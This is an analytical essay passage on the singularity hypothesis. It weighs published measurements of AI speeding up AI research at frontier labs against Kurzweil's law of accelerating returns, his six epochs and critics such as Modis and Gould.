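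| Years elapsed | Speed stays at 2 | Speed doubles every year | Speed-up halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 | 5.9 |

The three cases are identical after one year, so a single year of doubled progress isn't enough to tell which is happening. A large enough constant speed-up could still cause the changes the singularity hypothesis predicts, but a constant factor of two would only make them happen sooner.

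### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude and uses it to build later versions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude write and run code on its own. The share is measured in lines of code, and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a higher share, 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

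The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing minor faults that engineers had put off for years. People now have so much code to review that reviewing has become a bottleneck.

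In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype of a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as programming. The index uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

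Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and it used Claude to rate how much of the work Claude had done, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent also doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold, because a task counts towards the figure only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have produced the whole rise within six months.

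OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. It had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had done so. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

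By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of agent running time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time.

The same agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which are shorter than the longest tasks in OpenAI's definition of an intern. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures on code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers'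 time.

### What AI can do in research

AI systems do best on tasks with a fixed goal and automatic scoring. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

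Anthropic warns that the size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should read them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison shows a very large gain in one part of AI research in less than a year. It doesn't show how far a person would have got with a month instead of a day, and none of the models was building its own successor.

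In another experiment, Claude agents also had to come up with the ideas. They studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest expected score was what the weak model achieved alone, and the highest was what the strong model achieved when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between these scores in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent.

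The agents spent a combined 800 hours on this, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than they do in the training-code test.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions where quality was much harder to score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure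 rate, but they suggest that the agents' main weakness is judging what makes good research rather than carrying it out.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

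These percentages are high partly because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The test shows that the models are improving at choosing the next step, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

### Whether progress has become faster

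In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

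METR later measured the acceleration itself. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, including the test results of unreleased models, and let them interview staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

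METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

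The estimate uses an index that combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

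METR's estimate is compatible with the results Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, did not find a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the card put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twofold. But METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one had understated the acceleration.

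The staff's own estimates had risen much further by October, when users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because a gain in one person's output need not speed up the whole company. The gap between 12 and 2 shows that such estimates can be very misleading as measures of progress.

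METR's own figure may exaggerate the improvement, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which are the tasks that AI does best. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He said revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

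### The steady public index

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's public version, which covers models from all the leading companies, does not show a similar acceleration over the past year. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it rose from 150 (GPT-5) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year.

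The difference arises partly because Epoch can score only models it has access to. From Anthropic's released models alone, thezvi notes, someone could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. An acceleration inside one company could therefore take months to appear in the public index, and might never appear if other companies were ahead at the time.

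The meaning of "steady" also depends on how the index works. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index compares models that took different tests by using item response theory, which places models and tests on the same scale. In the simplest form of this method, each point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by the same factor. A straight line on such a scale means that the odds grow exponentially, as they do with steady gains in a chess rating. Good's loop could therefore be running while the index rises at a constant rate.

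A steady index is evidence against some claims, such as that AI made research ten times as fast across the industry for a year. If that had happened and the results had gone into released models, the line would have bent sharply. But a steady index doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because research may have become harder at the same time. If the annual gain would have fallen from 14 points to 10 without AI, researchers working 1.4 times as fast with it would have kept the gain at 14, and the line would have stayed straight. The index also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the growing amounts of money and computing power that companies put into research.

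In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That is almost exactly the size of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but the one Epoch found began when Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Since progress can nearly double its pace for other reasons, METR's attribution of Anthropic's acceleration to AI has to rest on evidence from inside the company, most of which is not public.

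### Whether the speed-up is growing

Anthropic's figures do not yet show compounding. Within a few weeks, the estimates rose from at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report, but these are successive estimates of the same change, made with more and more models, and the confidence interval for the last one includes the other two. To show compounding, researchers would need to find that each generation of AI raised the pace of research by more than the previous generation had, after allowing for additional staff and computing power. METR did say that AI's contribution had grown over time, which compounding requires, but a growing contribution could still level off.

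Trends in the length of tasks that AI can do may also provide evidence. METR measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Anthropic points out that the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is one change from slower to faster exponential growth, whereas compounding would keep shortening the doubling time.

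Anthropic's own examples don't show growth getting faster each year. Claude's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. That is about 22-fold growth in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to show a slowdown. Longer horizons are also becoming hard to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

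In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on how soon AI development might begin to escape human control. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they think some tentative extrapolations suggest that research projects lasting months will be automated by mid-2028.

When AI could complete tasks that take a person three months depends heavily on how quickly its time horizon doubles. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, which is between five and six doublings from the 12-hour horizon of March 2026. Roughly, AI would reach that length around the end of 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in the spring of 2029 if it doubled every seven. Even then, it would complete tasks of that length only half the time, on tests with clear criteria for success.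 The work that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do had no such criteria. The extrapolation is a good reason to prepare for the possibility that AI will develop its own successors, but it is not evidence that this will happen by either date.

Compounding also depends on whether other bottlenecks begin to slow research. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, though, and said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. If the conclusion is right, Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is unlikely to matter much in the near term.

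An incident at OpenAI suggests that computing power, at least, is scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its model Astra to more secure research environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the free machines, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on. OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them than ever, but its supply of computing power had also grown considerably, so AI can't account for the whole increase.

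Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagreed on whether the additional experiments are worth much, and no laboratory has released the data that would settle the question. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme intelligence-explosion scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. It describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

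### The claim that self-improvement always levels off

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then quickly plateaued. He concluded that the intelligence explosion was still an elegant theoretical possibility that nobody had observed.

His evidence doesn't support such a general claim. His main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose performance, he says, stopped improving after two to four additional steps of reasoning. A model takes those steps to answer one problem, and they don't change the model, so the plateau is little evidence of whether a model can help build a better successor.

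El Louadi also presents a graph in which progress from 2012 to 2025 follows a straight line, with no sudden acceleration. The graph plots expected performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power using a known scaling law (a formula that relates the two), rather than measured performance. The line would have been straight even if AI had begun to speed up its own development, because the calculation doesn't include any such effect.

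A second graph shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while annual gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't go above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum. El Louadi also argues that under the intelligence-explosion hypothesis, each improvement should take less effort than the last. The hypothesis doesn't require this, because progress can accelerate even as improvements get harder to find, provided the returns to research, r, are above 1.

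He had stronger grounds for writing that people had designed every major advance in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and that even systems that evolve or play against themselves search within limits people set. A system that can only adjust a fixed piece of code will eventually run out of improvements, as Claude must in the training-code test despite its initial 52-fold gain.

Much of this was still true in October 2026. Anthropic's researchers told METR that research advanced mainly with the help of AI, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. But the improvement that matters for the hypothesis happens over several generations of models, each helping people build the next, and METR's data show that process getting faster over its most recent year. Nobody has yet run the process without people choosing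 the direction, so there is no evidence on whether it would then level off.

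## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and six epochs of evolution

Ray Kurzweil draws on a record that goes back to the Big Bang, while the figures from AI laboratories cover a few years of work on one technology. He connects the singularity hypothesis to the claim about merging with machines more closely than any other writer. He argues that technology accelerates because it is an evolutionary process, that the development of life on Earth accelerated for the same reason, and that a merger of people with machines is the next stage. If he is right, rapid growth in computing is also evidence about where evolution is going.

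### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that every evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, because the methods that one stage produces help create the next. For example, the basic body plans that animals acquired in the Cambrian period allowed later evolution to concentrate on organs such as the brain. Similarly, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* calls this process "indirection," by which evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more advanced technology.

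A second feedback loop runs through money. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. His model of computing has two equations:

V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × N × V

V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computing. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially, which is the growth law with k = 1. If spending also grows exponentially, V grows as a double exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil prints at the end of his derivation has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly than that, but his assumptions do lead to the result he claims.)

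This model leaves out engineers and assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing. That might one day describe AI systems that do research, but it does not describe the twentieth century, when a growing number of people did the design work. A good fit to twentieth-century data is therefore evidence that computing power grew quickly, but only weak evidence that computers caused the growth.

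Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second 49 calculators and computers could do per $1,000, starting with the machines used in the 1890 American census. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

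He also estimated that the overall pace of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in technical approach, was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He seems to have reached this number by setting the pace at twice that of 2000 for the whole first decade, four times for the second, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, which gives a total of 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody can measure a year of progress.

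### The six epochs

Kurzweil presents the evolutionary half of his argument in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). He defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order" and divides its history by where the patterns are stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
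| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Biological methods combined with technology | Greatly expanded intelligence spreads through space |
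| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

Kurzweil expects the singularity to begin with the fifth epoch, when humans merge with machines both physically and cognitively. Devices in the brain would link its neurons to computers, combining a person's knowledge and skill at recognising patterns with a machine's speed, memory and ability to copy information easily. Human thought would no longer depend only on the brain's hundred trillion slow connections. In the interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, broadcast by Science Friday (2024), he compares the link to a smartphone whose answers appear in the user's mind.

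Kurzweil expected that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. The brain would then contribute almost nothing to the combined system. Hutter similarly predicted that the artificial part of an augmented person would make the brain superfluous. Kurzweil still calls the outcome human, because he thinks humans are essentially the species that tries to exceed its limits. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he cites, expected robots to be humanity's "evolutionary heirs".

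In the sixth epoch, this intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute as well as possible. Kurzweil thinks the speed of light may limit how quickly this happens, though he hopes someone will find a way around it.

### The forecasts of 2005 and 2024

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps his two main dates. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will be able to do anything a human can and will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicts the singularity for 2045. He had published the 2029 date in 1999. He told Science Friday that the experts at a Stanford conference on the forecast expected human-level AI to take a hundred years on average, and that nobody else thought it would take less than thirty.

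That forecast now looks much better than theirs, though it could still fail.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how AI would reach this point. He wrote in *The Six Epochs* that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works, and he expected to base software on that understanding. In *We Are the Borg*, an American Scholar review of the 2024 book, Sam Kean reports that Kurzweil now admits he has only a vague idea of how human cognition works. The neuroscientist David Linden had warned that scientists could collect brain data exponentially faster while their understanding grew only linearly. The AI systems that make 2029 plausible learned mainly from enormous amounts of text and images, without anyone copying the brain's design in detail.

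In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. In the 2024 interview he said that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴, about 1/150 of what he had forecast. The comparison is rough because the two figures may refer to different kinds of calculation.

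He also described the curve in 2024 as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". His figures start at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and amount to about 54 doublings in the 81 years he mentions, or one every 18 months. A straight line on a logarithmic graph means a constant growth rate, so this description conflicts with Kurzweil's double exponential of 2001.

Kurzweil has also lowered his estimate of how much computing human-level AI requires, to about a trillion calculations per second. At the 2024 price, that much computing costs less than $8. If hardware were all that mattered, human-level AI should have arrived years ago, so his 2029 date must depend on something besides the price of computing.

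Kurzweil predicted more for 2045 in his 2005 book than he does now. Radovan, in *On Technology and Evolution*, quotes the book's claim that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024, Kurzweil told *The Guardian* that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. The two figures measure different things, and Kurzweil doesn't explain how anyone would check either.

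Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* summarises the timetable in Kurzweil's 2024 book: digital copies of particular people in the late 2020s, brain-computer interfaces and nanobots (robots small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries) in the 2030s, and redesigned bodies in the 2040s and 2050s. Kean quotes Kurzweil's prediction that human thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s. The merger has barely begun. As of October 2026, neural implants were experimental aids for patients and did not make healthy people more intelligent, and no nanobot could travel through a brain to do so, as C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reported.

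Other forecasts about the physical world have also fared badly or remain doubtful. In 2005 Kurzweil expected devices in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nothing like them exists. He now expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, when each year of research would add at least a year to life expectancy. Sceptics quoted in Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* say that gains in life expectancy have slowed in the countries where people live longest.

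The economist John Quiggin noticed this difference between computing and everything else when he reviewed the first book, in a piece reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). His copy took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship, while he could have downloaded shelves of other books in minutes. Kean, like Thorstad, expects physical bottlenecks to slow progress, because tomatoes take time to grow however fast computers become. Kurzweil's own favourite example supports Kean's view, since Moderna designed its COVID vaccine in two days but testing it in people took most of 2020.

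### Why the milestones fall on a straight line

Kurzweil's evidence connecting biology to technology is a chart of milestones. For each event, from the origin of life to the personal computer, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next event, with both axes logarithmic. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes to show that evolution has accelerated continually and that technology has continued biological evolution.

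A list can produce the same line without any acceleration. Suppose that one important event happened every million years for a billion years. The pace is perfectly steady. Now suppose that a historian remembers recent events well and distant ones badly, and lists only these four:

| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000 million | 900 million |
| 100 million | 90 million |
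| 10 million | 9 million |
| 1 million | – |

The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the event's age. On logarithmic axes, dividing both the age and the gap by ten moves a point the same distance left and down, so the points form a straight line. Any list that thins out with age in this way will produce a straight line, whatever the true pace of events. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would also have found history accelerating towards his own time.

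After the first mammals, Kurzweil's list follows only the branch of the tree of life that leads to humans, with entries for primates, apes, the human family, upright walking, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. It includes none of the many changes beetles went through in the same period. The list probably makes finer distinctions along the human branch because they seem more important to a human author.

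Kurzweil anticipated a complaint about his selection of events, so he plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got a thicker version of the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", which also follow the line. Combining lists removes disagreements about dates and the oddities of individual authors, but not a bias that all the authors share, and they were all looking back from the present.

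Even if the chart were accurate, it would be a problem for Kurzweil. If the gap between milestones is always a fixed share of the time left before the chart ends, the gaps shrink to zero at the end date. The rate of change then follows a curve like von Foerster's rather than an exponential, and it reaches infinity at whatever date the chart was drawn. The current pace of doubling every decade also can't have held for long in the past, since ten thousand years of it would have multiplied the rate of change by about 10³⁰¹. Kurzweil would reply that the doubling itself has sped up, but the chart can't be used to confirm this until someone finds a way to choose milestones without favouring recent ones.

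Roodman's estimates of world product also accelerate and do not depend on a list of great events, so there is still evidence that human history has sped up. But these criticisms leave the long biological part of the chart without support, and Kurzweil needs that part to treat technology and evolution as one accelerating process.

### Modis and the levelling off of growth

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the milestones he had compiled. He argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. In 2002 he fitted both kinds of curve to the milestones, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the pace of change was already at its peak. His fit relies on the same doubtful list as Kurzweil's, so it is no better as a forecast, though the general argument about growth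 curves does not depend on the list.

The next table compares an exponential curve with a logistic curve that starts at the same speed and has a ceiling of 100 times the starting value. Time is in doublings of the exponential.

| Doublings | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 |

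After three doublings the curves differ by about 7 per cent, a difference easily missed in real data. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no such point, and the apparent knee depends on where the graph ends. A graph of ten doublings seems to turn upwards around the seventh, and a graph of twenty around the seventeenth. Modis pointed out that if the process is logistic, a quantity at the apparent knee may grow only about another hundredfold.

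Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that another then takes over. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, vacuum tubes to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits, so a series of S-shaped curves added up to one continuing exponential. He contrasts this with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran out of food and space. Technology can keep advancing, he argues, because each generation supplies better tools for the next and human ingenuity keeps producing new options. He admits that matter and energy set a final limit on computing but does not expect anyone to approach it this century.

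This is a good account of computing before 2001, and it refutes the simple argument that growth must stop when the current technology stops improving. It does not guarantee that a successor will be ready each time. Jets replaced propellers in aviation, but airliners have flown at roughly the same speed since the 1960s because no practical successor to jets followed. Kurzweil predicted that circuits on flat chips would reach their limit by 2019 and that three-dimensional ones, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace them. When he listed the successive technologies for Science Friday in 2024, the latest was still the integrated circuit. Computing had kept improving without the replacement he expected, which doesn't undermine the growth trend but adds no new evidence for his explanation of it.

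Researchers therefore have to examine each field separately to find out whether another technology can succeed its current one. Neither the shape of growth curves, which Modis cites against a successor, nor Kurzweil's view of technology as an evolutionary process is enough to settle the question.

### What evolves in each epoch

Only the second of the six epochs clearly satisfies the Darwinian conditions. The first does not, because atoms and simple molecules leave no offspring.

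Brains evolved by natural selection, but as organs of animals that reproduced through their genes. A crow that learns to open a nut doesn't pass its new neural connections to its chicks. They may learn the trick by watching, but then they copy the trick and not the brain. The third epoch therefore partly continues the second and is partly the beginning of culture.

Technology comes closer to a separate evolutionary process. Kurzweil says that human ingenuity supplies its variation, as mutation does in biology, and that changing markets act as its changing environment. Manufacturers copy designs that sell and drop those that don't, and new models inherit most of their parts from old ones. But his main evidence, the falling price of computing, can't show how much of the progress came from this selection and how much from engineers' foresight.

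The fifth epoch, in which human bodies and minds merge with machines, raises the hardest questions, and Kurzweil hardly addresses them. In particular, he gives no reason to think that natural selection would act on the merged unit. A woman with a billion nanobots linking her brain to a data centre would pass on her genes to her children but not the nanobots, which a company makes and a hospital would have to install in each child. The data centre's owner would update its software for her and every other customer at once. The variation here is mainly between products, and the market selects which designs are reproduced. The woman and her machines would function as one system but would not reproduce as one.

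In the sixth epoch, a single civilization fills the universe. If it stayed one connected mind, it would have no rivals or offspring, so selection among civilizations could not occur. If it split into colonies that copied themselves with differences, natural selection might begin again and would favour the colonies that spread fastest, whether or not they were the most intelligent.

### Direction without a goal

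Kurzweil's scheme also requires evolution to have a direction. He measures its progress by "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose, and he says the purpose in evolution is survival. By that standard, people are not obviously more advanced than bacteria, which have survived for more than three billion years and live in places where humans would die within minutes.

Natural selection has no goal because it depends only on which variants leave more offspring in their present surroundings. Being useful to a species a million years later cannot help a mutation spread now. Evolution can also make animals simpler. When some fish settled in dark caves, their descendants gradually lost their eyes, and tapeworms lost the gut that their ancestors had. John Gray, a philosopher who reviewed Kurzweil's books for The New York Review of Books, considers the removal of purpose from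 nature a key advance of Darwin's theory and objects that Kurzweil puts purpose back in.

Radovan agrees that evolution has no will, plan or aim, but concludes that Kurzweil's future is at least possible, since nothing in evolution guarantees that humans will remain its leading product. A process can also have a direction without having a goal, as water does when it runs downhill. This leaves open whether life tends to become more complex without such a goal.

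The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1996 book *Full House* that the most complex organisms could become more complex over time without any general tendency towards complexity. Life began near the minimum complexity needed to live. Lineages could not become much simpler, so random variation could only spread towards greater complexity. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. He ends up in the gutter without trying to, because the wall stops him from going the other way.

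Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum possible complexity, and at each step every lineage becomes one unit more complex or one unit simpler with equal probability, except that none can fall below the minimum. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex is about 34 above it. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 80 and 340. The maximum keeps rising even though no lineage above the minimum is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it, and lineages are still most concentrated near the minimum. Gould thought life follows this pattern. Most organisms are still bacteria, and people see a trend towards complexity because they look at the few most complex lineages.

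A general drive towards complexity should have made the simplest organisms more complex too, but bacteria have changed little in that respect. A drive that operates only in some lineages is harder to rule out. The toy model also slows down, taking a hundred times as long to raise the record tenfold. So Gould's account explains why maximum complexity has risen, but in this simple form it does not explain an acceleration. Evidence from a fair measure that the rise in biological complexity had accelerated would support a feedback process like Kurzweil's, but the milestone chart is not such a measure.

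Gould had argued that if the history of life could be run again, the outcome would be completely different and would almost certainly not include humans. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued the opposite in *Life's Solution* (2003), using cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their common ancestor had no such eye. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately. Conway Morris thought that only a limited number of designs work well, that selection repeatedly produces them, and that the emergence of something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

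Convergence shows that evolution can be fairly predictable without having a goal. The argument is strong for eyes, which evolved many times, and reasonable for problem-solving, which crows, apes and octopuses each developed to a considerable degree. It is weakest for language and for technology that improves from one generation to the next, which Kurzweil most needs it to cover and which appeared in only one lineage. Their appearance on Earth is no evidence that they are likely, because beings without them would not be asking how likely they are. Even if Conway Morris is right about intelligence, there are no independent examples of the step from intelligent animals to animals merged with machines.

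Kurzweil could give up natural selection and use "evolution" only for cumulative change, in which each stage builds on what earlier stages left behind. Most of his history would then be true, since brains required DNA, technology required brains, and today's chips required earlier computers. But calling a process evolution would no longer predict anything about its future. A process that builds on its past can accelerate, slow down or stop, as progress in aircraft speed did. Merging with machines would continue evolution in this sense, but so would being replaced by them, or a nuclear war, since the bombs are also products of an evolved species. The forecast of a merger would then have to rest on evidence about implants, software and what people choose to do, rather than on the two billion years before the first complex cell.

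### Forerunners and the charge of religion

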